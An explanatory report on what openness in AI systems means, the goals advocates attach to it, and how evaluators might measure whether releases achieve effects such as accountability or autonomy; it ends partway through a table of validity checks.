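# Defining and measuring the intended effects of openness in AI systems

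## What openness in AI means and what it is expected to achieve

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means making parts of an AI system, or information about it, available to people outside the organisation that built it. A chatbot's developer may only let the public type questions into a web page, or may publish the trained model, program code and training data for anyone to download. The practice comes from open source software, and its advocates expect similar benefits. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998, lists autonomy, transparency, easy reuse and collaborative improvement in its *Open Source AI Definition* of October 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, adds outside evaluation, accountability, faster research, competition and better handling of sensitive data in *AI Openness* (2025), but notes that these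 gains often depend on computing power, data and skilled people. Hugging Face (2026), a company whose website hosts more than two million models, links openness to national sovereignty because a government can run a downloaded model on domestic hardware and under its own laws.

All of these are predictions about what people and institutions will do after a release. They can be tested empirically, but this is hard while the word "open" covers so many different kinds of release.

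### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or image generator runs on a model, a large mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. The developer chooses the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. Training then sets the weights, the numbers those calculations use. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

The OECD points out that "code" covers two programs that a developer can publish separately. Training code prepares the data and fits the model to it, while inference code runs the finished model on new inputs. A release can also include the training data, documentation (technical reports, test results, instructions for use) and a licence, which sets the legal terms on which outsiders may use what the developer has published. Some licences forbid commercial use or particular applications. About half of the models covered in the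 Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* had no licence, which leaves users unsure what the developer permits.

A finished product usually contains more than the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can hide content filters layered on top of the model, so someone who tests the product may mistake the filters' behaviour for the model's.

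Training data causes the most trouble, because it may include copyrighted or personal material that the developer has no right to pass on. The Open Source Initiative therefore accepts "data information" instead, a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Critics object that the definition should have required the data itself. The debate continues, and in 2026 the Initiative began a series of public discussions on the definition's future, the Open Source AI Salons (2026).

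### Degrees of release

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argue in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that openness is composite and a matter of degree, because a developer can publish or withhold each part of an AI system separately. They warn against "open-washing", where a company calls its model open because it has published the weights under a permissive licence, but does not disclose how it trained the model.

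Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out a six-point scale that later proposals, such as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), still take as a reference. At the fully closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system; Google announced its image generator Imagen in this way. In a staged release the developer lets the system out in steps and watches for misuse between them, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published four successively larger versions of the language model GPT-2 over nine months. Hosted access means that outsiders type into an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Through an application programming interface (API), outsiders' own programs can query the model and sometimes adapt it, but the developer can log what they do and cut them off. A downloadable release hands over the weights. Full openness adds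 everything else, as when the research collective EleutherAI published its language model GPT-J along with the training data. (Staged release fits the scale awkwardly, since it describes a timetable and can end at almost any of the other points.)

Making an AI system more open gives outside researchers more to examine and leaves the developer with less control. A company can close an API account, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards.

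For the open end of the scale, the digital ministers of the G7 countries agreed a finer vocabulary in Paris on May 29, 2026, after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative. Their document is not binding. It asks anyone who describes an AI system as open to state which components are available, and it proposes four labels:

| Label | Weights and inference code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
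|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | In full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | In full, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Optional | Optional | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Optional | Optional | Restricts use, for instance by purpose or country |

Common usage is looser, and most people, as well as the OECD, speak of open weights whenever the trained weights are public, whatever the licence. Most AI described as open is open only in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla also describes a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national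 model.

### What carries over from open source software

In the 1950s, computer users could read and change the programs they ran. When companies later began to sell software that users could not read or change, the free software movement of the 1980s responded with a list of rights for users. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* calls a program free if its users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, share copies, and share their changed versions. From 1998, the Open Source Initiative promoted much the same practice, with more emphasis on its usefulness to business. In 2024, it restated the four freedoms for AI as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system.

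Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write, which the GNU Project defines as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". For most software, a programmer who has the source code and permission to change it needs only an ordinary computer to edit and rebuild the program. However, some devices will not run any version that the owner has modified, which makes the right to change the program useless in practice, and the GNU Project does not count the program on such a device as free. With AI models, this gap between permission and ability is much wider, for two reasons.

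Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, because weights are numbers produced by training rather than written instructions. The Open Source Initiative, in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, contrasts language models with Linux, an operating system kernel that people wrote line by line and can reliably rebuild from its source. Even the original developers of a language model struggle to repeat its training exactly. Publishing the training code does not fully solve the problem. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence systems*, explain that in systems that score or sort cases, such as credit scoring, the result also depends on settings that often lie outside the code, and sometimes even on the order in which the data went in. They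 recommend treating the model as a black box and testing it with invented cases to see what it decides. To "study" a model therefore largely means to test it, which takes time, equipment and some idea of what to look for.

The other reason is cost. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. The weights alone require eleven H100s, and working memory for very long texts raises the total to twelve, or $300,000 before servers and electricity. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two cuts this to eight processors and $200,000, at some risk to quality. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, needs 3.25 terabytes of memory if it adjusts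 all the weights, about four times as much as the model itself. Some newer models need more hardware. K3, whose weights were released in July 2026, needs at least eight machines with eight processors each, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report.

These figures describe the largest models, and people can work around them by renting processors by the hour, fine-tuning only a small number of weights, or using smaller models. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Users can also have someone else host the model. DeepSeek v3 takes about $256,000 worth of processors to run locally, yet in early 2025 it cost at most 27 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input through an API. API users send the host every query and rely on it to keep providing the model, so cheap access is poor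 evidence of independence. The OECD seems to have drawn a lesson from such cases. Its 2026 paper for the G7 counts computing resources among the things whose availability makes AI open, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

### Release properties, afforded actions and intended effects

A licence may permit something that hardly anyone can do, and people may do it without the hoped-for result. To keep these matters apart, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, use a distinction that they drew from definitions of openness across many academic fields. A release property is a checkable fact about how a developer released a system, such as its licence or the presence of a particular document. An afforded action is something the release lets outsiders do, such as use, study, modify or share the system. An intended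 effect is the result that openness is supposed to bring about, such as accountability or independence. (Paris and colleagues write "desired effect".)

Discussions of how one leads to the other often mention two instruments. One is the model card, a short standard document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it was trained and tested, and where it fails. Outsiders can use it to decide what to check, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse list model cards among the documents that feed into audits.

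In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. Auditors often have no access to a system's inner workings and instead analyse its outputs for errors or bias (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024, *AI and transparency*).

Suppose a company releases the weights of a speech-to-text model, along with a model card that lists its error rate and the accents the company tested. Hospitals begin to use the model for medical notes. The card's existence is a release property, which anyone can easily confirm. A researcher at a patients' association sees from the card that the company never tested a certain regional accent, so she downloads the model and finds that it garbles drug names spoken in that accent. Her examination is an afforded action. The association takes her findings to the health regulator, which demands an explanation from the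 company and orders it to correct the fault or withdraw the product. The release has then contributed to accountability, an intended effect, because the company has had to answer for its conduct.

The process can fail at several points. The company might leave the accents out of the model card. The researcher might have no recordings to test with, or no machine that can run the model. Or she might publish her results and find that no authority has the power to act on them. The company has published a card in every case, so it would get the same mark in a survey that only counted model cards.

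Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, use "failures of openness" for cases where the release properties are in place but the afforded action or the intended effect does not follow. In one of their examples, a licence lets everyone modify a model, but most people cannot fine-tune it because that takes too much computing power. The developer may be unable to help, since chip prices and export controls also affect who can get the hardware. In another, an organisation publishes a language model for speakers of a minority dialect, with data, code and a free licence. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they can download and change it, or local institutions may adapt it once and then lack the money to maintain it. This scenario is fictional, so it shows how openness can fail but not how often. It also shows that a release has to be evaluated for particular users, and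 some time after the release date.

### Why transparency is not yet accountability

Transparency and accountability are the intended effects that people most easily confuse. Transparency means that a given audience can obtain and understand the information it needs about a system or its developer. An engineer may learn a lot from training code that is useless to a hospital patient, and Aula and Erkkilä note that developers, users, regulators and the general public all need different things from transparency. More disclosure can even reduce transparency if the few important facts become hard to find among the published data.

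Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and Hauer and colleagues apply it to AI. The actor may be an AI system's developer, its operator or both, and the forum may be a supervisory authority, a consumer agency, a campaign group or the public. These forums differ greatly in power. For example, a campaign group can question and judge, but it usually has to persuade another body to impose a fine.

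Published information mainly helps with the explaining part of this process. It does not let the forum check the explanation, and Hauer and colleagues consider the scope for sound judgement very limited with disclosure alone. They therefore also ask for inspectability, meaning a way for a third party to explore how the system behaves, such as an API that accepts test cases. Open weights can provide this, often better than an API does, to people who can run them.

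For disclosure to produce accountability, someone must inspect what is disclosed and have the standing to act on it. Aula and Erkkilä observe that disclosures often lack a critical audience, because most citizens have neither the knowledge nor the resources to challenge an algorithm. Disclosure may also change nothing if the practice it reveals is legal, as much of the trade in personal data is. In their view, selective disclosure can itself be harmful because it gives users a false sense of security. Open weights also make it harder to determine who is responsible. If a hospital's supplier fine-tunes a downloaded model and patients are harmed, the original developer, the supplier and the hospital can each blame the others, however much information all three have published.

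Accountability does not always require publicity. A regulator with the right to inspect a closed system in confidence can question its developer and impose a penalty without making anything public. Evidence that a release has made a developer more accountable would therefore have to show which body questioned the developer, what powers it had, and what the developer had to do as a result.

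## Which effects should count: conceptual studies and consultations

Accountability is one of many results that people hope for from open AI, and anyone who evaluates openness must first decide which results to look for, because the choice affects the verdict. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a translation model but doesn't disclose the training data. A small firm that wants cheap translation would benefit a lot, but the release wouldn't help a translator find out whether the company trained the model on her work. Researchers have approached the choice by studying what "open" means in other fields and by asking experts and campaigners what they want openness to achieve.

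### What "open" means across academic fields

Paris and colleagues drew their distinction between release properties, afforded actions and intended effects from a large body of literature. They searched three academic databases for English-language articles published between 1980 and 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title. The search returned 555,216 abstracts from a wide range of fields, including surgery and economics. After the team removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 224,123 remained.

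There were too many to read, so the researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They settled on 80 topics, which kept most unrelated meanings apart without producing too many near-duplicates. From each topic they took at most two concepts of openness, 98 in all, including open government, open source, open fracture and open circuit. Abstracts rarely include definitions, so they looked up at least five formal definitions of each concept and grouped the ideas in them by hand.

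They arrived at three themes. Interactivity means exchange between the inside and the outside of something, and covers access, inspection, distribution, reuse and collaboration. Freedom means the removal of obstacles and controls, as when an open university drops its entry requirements. It includes autonomy, but also what the researchers call non-isolation, where a boundary lets things through whether or not anyone wants it to. An open fracture is open in this sense, and so is an AI model whose published inner workings help an attacker manipulate it. Inclusiveness covers fairness, diversity and democratisation, which means spreading power or knowledge across a population.

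Paris and colleagues then compared this map with what people write about open AI. They found that people writing about open AI stress access, inspection, reuse, democratisation and "organic" openness, which means the absence of outside control over how people use a thing, but neglect non-isolation, autonomy, fairness and diversity. They also call for more work on collaboration. Advocates praise it as a benefit of openness but leave it out of the definition, so a model can count as open source AI even if a single company built it and accepts no outside contributions.

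This diagnosis is the researchers' own interpretation, since they did not count how often AI papers mention each idea. It is doubtful for autonomy, which the Open Source Initiative lists first among the benefits of open source AI. Paris and colleagues themselves point to the Initiative's rule that nobody should need permission to reuse a component. Their case is stronger for diversity. Language models work poorly in languages with little written material, and speakers of those languages can adapt an open model to their needs. But writers on AI treat such adaptation as a welcome consequence of openness, not as part of what it means.

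A survey of usage can turn up meanings that AI developers have overlooked, but it cannot show which of them AI ought to adopt, because surgeons and electrical engineers use the same word as the open source movement for different purposes. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed ideas that academics seldom discuss or that appear mainly in other languages. They also decline to adopt one meaning they found, "organic" openness, because applying it to AI would mean less regulation, which they consider potentially dangerous. They could not have drawn this judgement about harm from article abstracts.

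Distinctions between kinds of openness in education apply well to AI. Open educational resources are free materials, an open university is an institution that admits anyone, and open education is the ideal of a whole field that people can enter. Free textbooks do not help someone who has no time to study. Similarly, a large supply of downloadable models might leave the AI field as hard to enter as before. Paris and colleagues propose measuring how far the openness of systems opens up the field.

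### Stating properties, actions and effects together

Current definitions of open AI mostly specify who may use, study, modify or share a system, which parts of it, and on what terms. Paris and colleagues have two objections to defining openness only by these actions.

Critics raise two objections to defining openness by the actions it enables. First, the actions may be unattainable. Even with every component and thorough documentation, a large part of the population could not study an AI system properly. A promise that anyone can study it is then either untrue or means only that nobody forbids it. By contrast, anyone can check whether a release includes a model card. Second, people may perform the action without producing the intended result, since being able to inspect a model does not guarantee a proper audit. The critics suggest that naming the audit in the definition would give developers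 a reason to arrange one. They recommend that a definition state the properties of the release, the actions these make possible, and the purpose of those actions.

Including effects in a definition creates two problems that they do not discuss. If a model must be audited to count as open, nobody can investigate whether openness leads to audits, because every open model has been audited by definition. A developer also could not tell on the day of release whether its model was open, since that would depend on what auditors did later.

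The recommendation holds if it describes how to make a claim about openness rather than when the label may be used. A developer might write, "We publish the weights and our test questions so that outside laboratories can repeat our tests, errors come to light, and we correct them." As in the hospital example, each part of that sentence can be true while the next is false.

### Competing lists of goals

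The longest list of purposes comes from the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen potential benefits, including reproducible research, education, security through wide scrutiny, cheaper public procurement, freedom from dependence on one supplier, better tools for regulators, lower energy use and stronger competition.

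Some entries are actions that openness makes possible, such as giving people the tools to train models on varied data, while others are effects, such as a weaker hold by dominant companies. One entry is to "foster the unexpected or the unimagined", which nobody can specify beforehand. Another is that openness makes recourse possible for people harmed by a decision, on the grounds that closed systems offer none. That goes too far, since a court can order a bank to reconsider a loan application whatever software the bank used.

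An appendix is more useful for measurement because it links specific components to their uses. Published test data lets outsiders check a developer's results. Copies of the weights saved at intervals during training let scientists study how a model learns, and the finished weights let other developers adapt it. A release can therefore serve some of these purposes but not others, depending on which components it includes.

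The group's framework has since appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which announced the publication in August 2026, lists safety, competition and accountability as the promises that openness should fulfil. The framework sets no correct level of openness and leaves developers and regulators to weigh each case. People who disagree about goals can therefore all use its vocabulary, but a regulator cannot use it to establish that a given release is not open enough.

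In *Unbundling AI Openness*, the legal and engineering scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma go further into the conflicts, setting out how openness can both help and harm five policy goals: public safety, innovation and competition, democratisation, accountability, and national security. For example, open operating records help investigators find out why a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, but open records from a fraud-detection system help criminals avoid it. On competition, they note that Google gave away TensorFlow, a popular toolkit for building AI, but designed it to run best on Google's own cloud service, so the toolkit's spread also brought Google customers.

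They also distinguish liberalisation, which removes barriers to using AI, from democratisation, which gives more people a say in how it develops. Advocates often conflate the two, but a free chatbot does only the first. National security can be hard to reconcile with either, because a model that spreads to many countries looks like a success for access but may look like a loss to a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

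In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), written for the Open Technology Institute at New America, a US think tank, Trivedi and Meysenburg base their case for openness on democratic values. They expect openness to improve public accountability, innovation and competition, education and research, and security. They argue that outsiders could invent freely on the early internet until a few large companies came to control most online activity, and that open models could keep AI from going the same way. For them, openness includes knowing who made the decisions about a model and why, as well as having its code. They concede that openness alone cannot democratise AI while the industry remains so concentrated, which is one reason for the growing interest in publicly run AI. The AI Now Institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024) likewise values openness as a challenge to concentrated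 power.

Independence has become a prominent goal of openness in 2026. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence and more agency for people over AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, focuses on independence for states, and argues that countries unable to build the largest models can still gain influence through open source.

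A claim of independence needs to specify from whom and for how long. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it exchanges one dependency for another. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that access to a model does not give users the knowledge or ability to replace it. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a dispute with the supplier, but may still need that supplier for the next version.

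The most recent consultation gathered people with more varied aims. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered. After a day of talks, participants worked in groups of seven to nine over three sessions, imagining a desirable world ten years ahead, proposing actions that might lead to it, and listing open research questions. Their visions centred on social and economic justice, human connection, democratic governance, personal agency and environmental sustainability. They described AI as a shared resource under collective care.

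The organisers had expected agreement, but it broke down once the groups moved from visions to actions. The analysts identified four tensions, mostly from proposals that could not easily coexist and only rarely from open argument. Their account therefore shows which positions exist among people who work on the subject, but not how many people hold each. More than half of those registered came from universities, and most were based in the United States. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped run the event.

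The table lists the main goals. Many of them benefit different people, so one release can satisfy some advocates and disappoint others.

| Goal | Intended beneficiaries | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Research and education | Scientists, students, hobbyists | Basdevant and colleagues; Trivedi and Meysenburg |
| Innovation and competition | New and small companies, and their customers | Basdevant and colleagues; Nobel and colleagues; Trivedi and Meysenburg; Mozilla |
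| Accountability | Regulators, and people affected by AI decisions | Basdevant and colleagues; Nobel and colleagues; Trivedi and Meysenburg; Mozilla |
| Safety and security | The general public | Basdevant and colleagues; Nobel and colleagues; Trivedi and Meysenburg; Mozilla |
| Independence from suppliers | AI users, public bodies, states without large developers | Basdevant and colleagues; Giandana Gigena; *Europe and Open Source AI* |
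| National security and leadership | One state and its allies | Nobel and colleagues |
| A say in how AI develops | Civil society, small firms, local communities | Nobel and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
| Redistribution of power | People outside the dominant companies | AI Now Institute; Smith and colleagues |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | Speakers of poorly served languages | Basdevant and colleagues; Paris and colleagues |
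| Environmental sustainability | Everyone, including future generations | Basdevant and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |

### Is openness an end or a means?

Some workshop participants treated openness as valuable in itself. The free software movement supports this view, since it regards its four freedoms as users' rights, and people do not normally have to show good results to keep a right.

There is also a practical argument for not demanding results. Trivedi and Meysenburg point out that when Linus Torvalds released the Linux kernel in 1991, he could not have predicted that it would run on billions of phones. If funders or regulators had insisted on a list of expected benefits, the list would have left out the most important one. On this view, the sensible policy is to open as much as possible and see what people do with it.

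Linux is a poor guide to what usually happens, though, because people remember it for its success. Estimating how often openness succeeds would also require counting the open projects that nobody adopted. The argument from rights has a different weakness, since few people may be able to use a freedom that everyone formally has. Paris and colleagues give the example of open source software development, which anyone can join in theory, but sexism has kept many women away in practice.

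One workshop group wrote that "open = inclusive" and "open = unbiased". These are claims about effects, and they are not true in general. A model that has learned prejudices from its training text keeps them when the developer publishes the weights. Publication may make the bias easier to find, but someone still has to look for it and correct the model.

The other camp sees openness as a means to other ends. Nobel and colleagues call it "a policy tool" that is neither good nor bad in itself, and Basdevant and colleagues remark that people seldom pursue openness for its own sake. They also report EleutherAI's worry that scoring transparency can turn it from a tool into the goal. Under the instrumental view, a policymaker can decide how open each component should be and abandon a form of openness that does not work.

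Open source developers have reason to be uneasy about this, because they may face tests that their closed competitors escape. For example, a volunteer group that publishes everything could be questioned about its social benefits when a company that publishes nothing is not. The fair response is to apply the same test to both, and one workshop proposal accordingly ruled out "higher expectations" of open models than of closed ones.

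The dispute over whether openness is a right or a means mainly affects how far measurement must go. Both views require looking beyond the licence to whether people are really able to study and change the system. Someone who regards openness as a right can stop there, but someone who regards it as a means must also measure its effects.

### Should openness be compulsory or conditional?

Smith and colleagues report that one group at the workshop made contradictory proposals, including both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities."

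The case for requiring disclosure by law is that voluntary disclosure lets developers choose what to show, and a legal duty would take that choice away. Nobel and colleagues observe that companies publish flattering performance figures, hold back others, and have little incentive to invite scrutiny. Smith and colleagues add that there are respectable reasons for almost any degree of openness, so a company can defend whichever degree suits its business.

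However, publication is irreversible, whereas a regulator that wrongly lets a company keep something secret can still order its release later. Some workshop participants had this in mind when they argued that certain data and knowledge should stay closed for cultural or ethical reasons, or because the people concerned never consented.

Nobel and colleagues overstate the contrast between AI and ordinary software when they argue that irreversibility is worse for AI because developers cannot patch a flawed model. A developer can publish a corrected version, and Basdevant and colleagues mention projects that aim to let outsiders submit repairs to a model's weights, much as programmers submit fixes to code. Old copies remain in circulation, as they do with software, and the problem is that anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep one.

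Much of the disagreement shrinks once people specify what they would make compulsory. A duty to publish weights for everyone is much stronger than a duty to let qualified researchers test a system. The workshop's proposals included the weaker duty as a minimum for corporate models, and Nobel and colleagues suggest tiers of access, with only trusted regulators receiving sensitive operating data.

Public funding is another way to promote openness. Participants proposed making openness the norm in publicly funded systems, with narrow exceptions where it would endanger vulnerable groups. *Europe and Open Source AI* proposes that the European Union require compliance with the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum for funding, and reward developers who go further. Developers who dislike the terms can decline the money, so such rules would not bind companies rich enough to do without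 it, which are the ones that advocates of compulsion worry about most.

Legal liability divides people along similar lines. The workshop's proposals included both a "safe harbor for open developers", which would shield them from lawsuits, and a regime holding developers responsible for foreseeable harms. Trivedi and Meysenburg oppose export controls, licensing requirements and broad liability for what others do with a model, because they expect these to leave AI in the hands of a few powerful companies. The counterargument is that without liability, the losses from foreseeable harms fall on victims who had no part in the decision to release.

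### Is freedom from restrictions on use a goal or a hazard?

Open source licences allow use for any purpose. Meta's Llama 2 licence, by contrast, prohibits certain uses, as do the Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences written to prevent misuse while keeping most other freedoms.

The best reason to want no restrictions is that whoever can forbid a harmful use can also forbid a legitimate one, perhaps under pressure from a government. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists under authoritarian rule need tools that no company can withdraw. Security research benefits too. According to Trivedi and Meysenburg, a researcher who runs a model on her own machine can simulate attacks that a hosted service's terms might not allow.

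Unfortunately, the activist's persecutors have the same freedom. Nobel and colleagues note that authoritarian governments have used facial recognition models trained on public datasets to track dissidents, and that others have used AI to make fake sexual images of real people.

Defenders of unrestricted use answer that a licence will not stop a criminal, and that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in 2024, when it advised the government not to restrict the availability of model weights for now and to build up its ability to monitor the risks. The Open Source Initiative similarly prefers labelling and evaluating open models to shutting them out of the US market in *Openness Made All of This Possible*.

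Some advocates claim more than the evidence supports. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* said in 2023 that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, "not more dangerous". Trivedi and Meysenburg, who favour openness, accept that open models add a worrying risk in at least one area, the generation of child sexual abuse material. Scrutiny may make technology safer on balance, but an evaluator would have to count both the safety gains and the added risks to know.

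It therefore makes little sense for an evaluation to count "no restrictions on use" as a benefit already achieved, because it is a property of the release, and its good and bad consequences depend on the model. For example, a speech recogniser for a minority language and a tool for swapping faces in videos could have the same licence, yet one could be judged beneficial and the other harmful.

### Who should choose the goals?

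In practice, developers usually choose which effects count. They know which components they can legally publish and what it takes to prepare them, and many of them work without pay. If others add goals to a project that its contributors never accepted, the contributors may leave. Some participants in a workshop held by Smith and colleagues feared that higher expectations would discourage people from contributing or slow them down.

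The objection is that developers tend to choose goals that suit themselves. Paris and colleagues note that openness gives the most power to people who build applications on top of published models. A jobseeker rejected by a hiring program gets nothing from a permissive licence. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) makes the broader complaint that two letters from the AI industry that seem to contradict each other point towards the same future, and that the argument over "open" and "safe" AI leaves the companies' power untouched.

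Workshop participants wanted communities to make real decisions as well as being consulted. Affected people often know things developers do not, such as which errors cause the most damage in their daily lives, or which recordings and stories they would never have agreed to share. If a release is supposed to help speakers of a minority language, those speakers can best say what would help them.

But communities disagree internally, and it is hard to find people who can represent them. The workshop's organisers sought people with experience of equity and human rights work and let invitees nominate others, yet academics still outnumbered everyone else. Smith and colleagues themselves call for more participants from poorer countries. A badly chosen panel could make it look as if the public had consented to a developer's preferences.

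One workable division is to hold developers to the release properties, which they control, and let the intended beneficiaries decide which effects count as success. That still leaves conflicts between groups. Nobel and colleagues describe one involving COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its predictions were equally accurate for different racial groups, but among people who did not reoffend, it marked Black defendants as high-risk more often. When groups reoffend at different rates, no program can satisfy both standards of fairness. Nobel and colleagues believe that open methods would have revealed this conflict much earlier. The courts and the public would still have had to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

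## Turning a goal into a measure

Once people agree on what a release should achieve, they need a way to tell whether it did. Goals such as "autonomy" and "accountability" are too vague to measure directly. Social scientists face the same difficulty in measuring democracy and media bias, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply social science methods to the evaluation of AI.

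Evaluators who follow this approach start with everything people mean by a word and narrow it to an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. They then choose indicators, which are scored questions such as "Has the developer published the training data?", and a rule for combining the answers. They write the questionnaire or scoring instructions and collect data only after these steps.

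Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often skip defining the concept they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, define a stereotype only loosely, so the paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts. Someone who measures transparency with a list of documents, without first defining it, makes the same mistake. A written definition also lets more people take part, since a teacher can object to a definition of autonomy more easily than to a scoring script.

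### The steps from goal to number

The goals of openness are changes that a release is supposed to cause, so a definition has to include a claim about cause and effect. Take the minority-dialect model that an organisation publishes in the fictional case from Paris and Rismani. Measuring its success takes five steps:

1. Name the audience and the expected change. Local developers, teachers and public institutions should be able to shape the technology that uses their dialect, without depending on outsiders.
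2. Write down the causal chain. The organisation publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a free licence (release properties). Local developers find out about the model, run it and adapt it (afforded actions). They then keep their versions going by themselves, which gives the community more autonomy (the intended effect).
3. Choose an indicator for each link, such as the share of local developers who know about the model.
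4. Choose a comparison, in order to estimate what would have happened without the release.
5. Set a threshold, meaning the result that will count as success.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, shows why the goal has to come first. Its example is red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. If the aim is to discover unforeseen harms, the organisers need a varied group of testers who are free to try anything. If the aim is to check a particular safeguard, specialists with a fixed procedure may do better. Similarly, academic papers about the dialect model would be good evidence that it helps research, but little evidence about the speakers' autonomy.

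Bogen also recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before the test. Otherwise, almost any result can pass for a success. If three schools use the dialect model, its developer can call that a promising start while a critic calls it a failure.

### What would have happened without the release?

Counts of citations, downloads and studies cannot show the effect of releasing a model without a comparison. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) calls the uptake of Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights Meta began to release in 2023, a "natural experiment". The original LLaMA paper had about 15,800 citations, the most popular version had 7.7 million downloads, and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies had used models derived from LLaMA. But these are raw counts, and a natural experiment needs a comparison group that did not receive the treatment.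 Without LLaMA, some of the safety researchers would probably have used another model.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, made a real comparison. He linked AI publications to activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used a method called difference-in-differences. This takes the change in a group that the event should affect and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it should not:

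effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Research-related activity among language model researchers rose significantly after the LLaMA release. Habibi uses GitHub activity as a stand-in for research and warns against strong causal claims. The method assumes that language model researchers and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without the release. That is doubtful because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than three months before LLaMA, and excitement about it could also have made language model researchers more active.

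Comparing open models directly with closed ones is even less reliable, because developers choose which models to open. Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model when its benchmark score was 10 points (out of 100) further ahead of the best existing open model's. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that Chinese labs are more likely than US labs to release models openly. If schools got worse results from open models than from closed ones, that might be because the open models were weaker to begin with.

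### Does the indicator capture the concept?

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. For example, a count of model cards is a valid measure of how many developers publish them, but a poor measure of how many developers are accountable.

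Most indicators of openness are proxies, observable things that stand in for something harder to observe. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, scores what developers disclose as a proxy for how transparent they are. A proxy can go wrong by leaving out part of the concept or by being affected by things outside it. Downloads have both faults as a measure of use, because they leave out people who copy a model from a colleague and include automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same files. A disclosure law has the first fault if it requires the wrong information (a specification gap).

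*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against proxies chosen because they are easy to score. The problem is common in AI evaluation, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because nobody has shown what they measure.

Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to check validity. The table applies them to a possible measure of autonomy in the dialect case: the share of local organisations that say they could keep their version of the model running without the original developer.

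| Type of validity | What to ask | What might go wrong with the autonomy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A teacher points out that nobody asked who owns the servers |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept, and only those? | It covers technical skill but not control over the training data |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Organisations that claim to be self-sufficient fail a trial month without support |
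| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | The scores simply follow the organisations' budgets |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Organisations with their own technicians score no higher than the rest |
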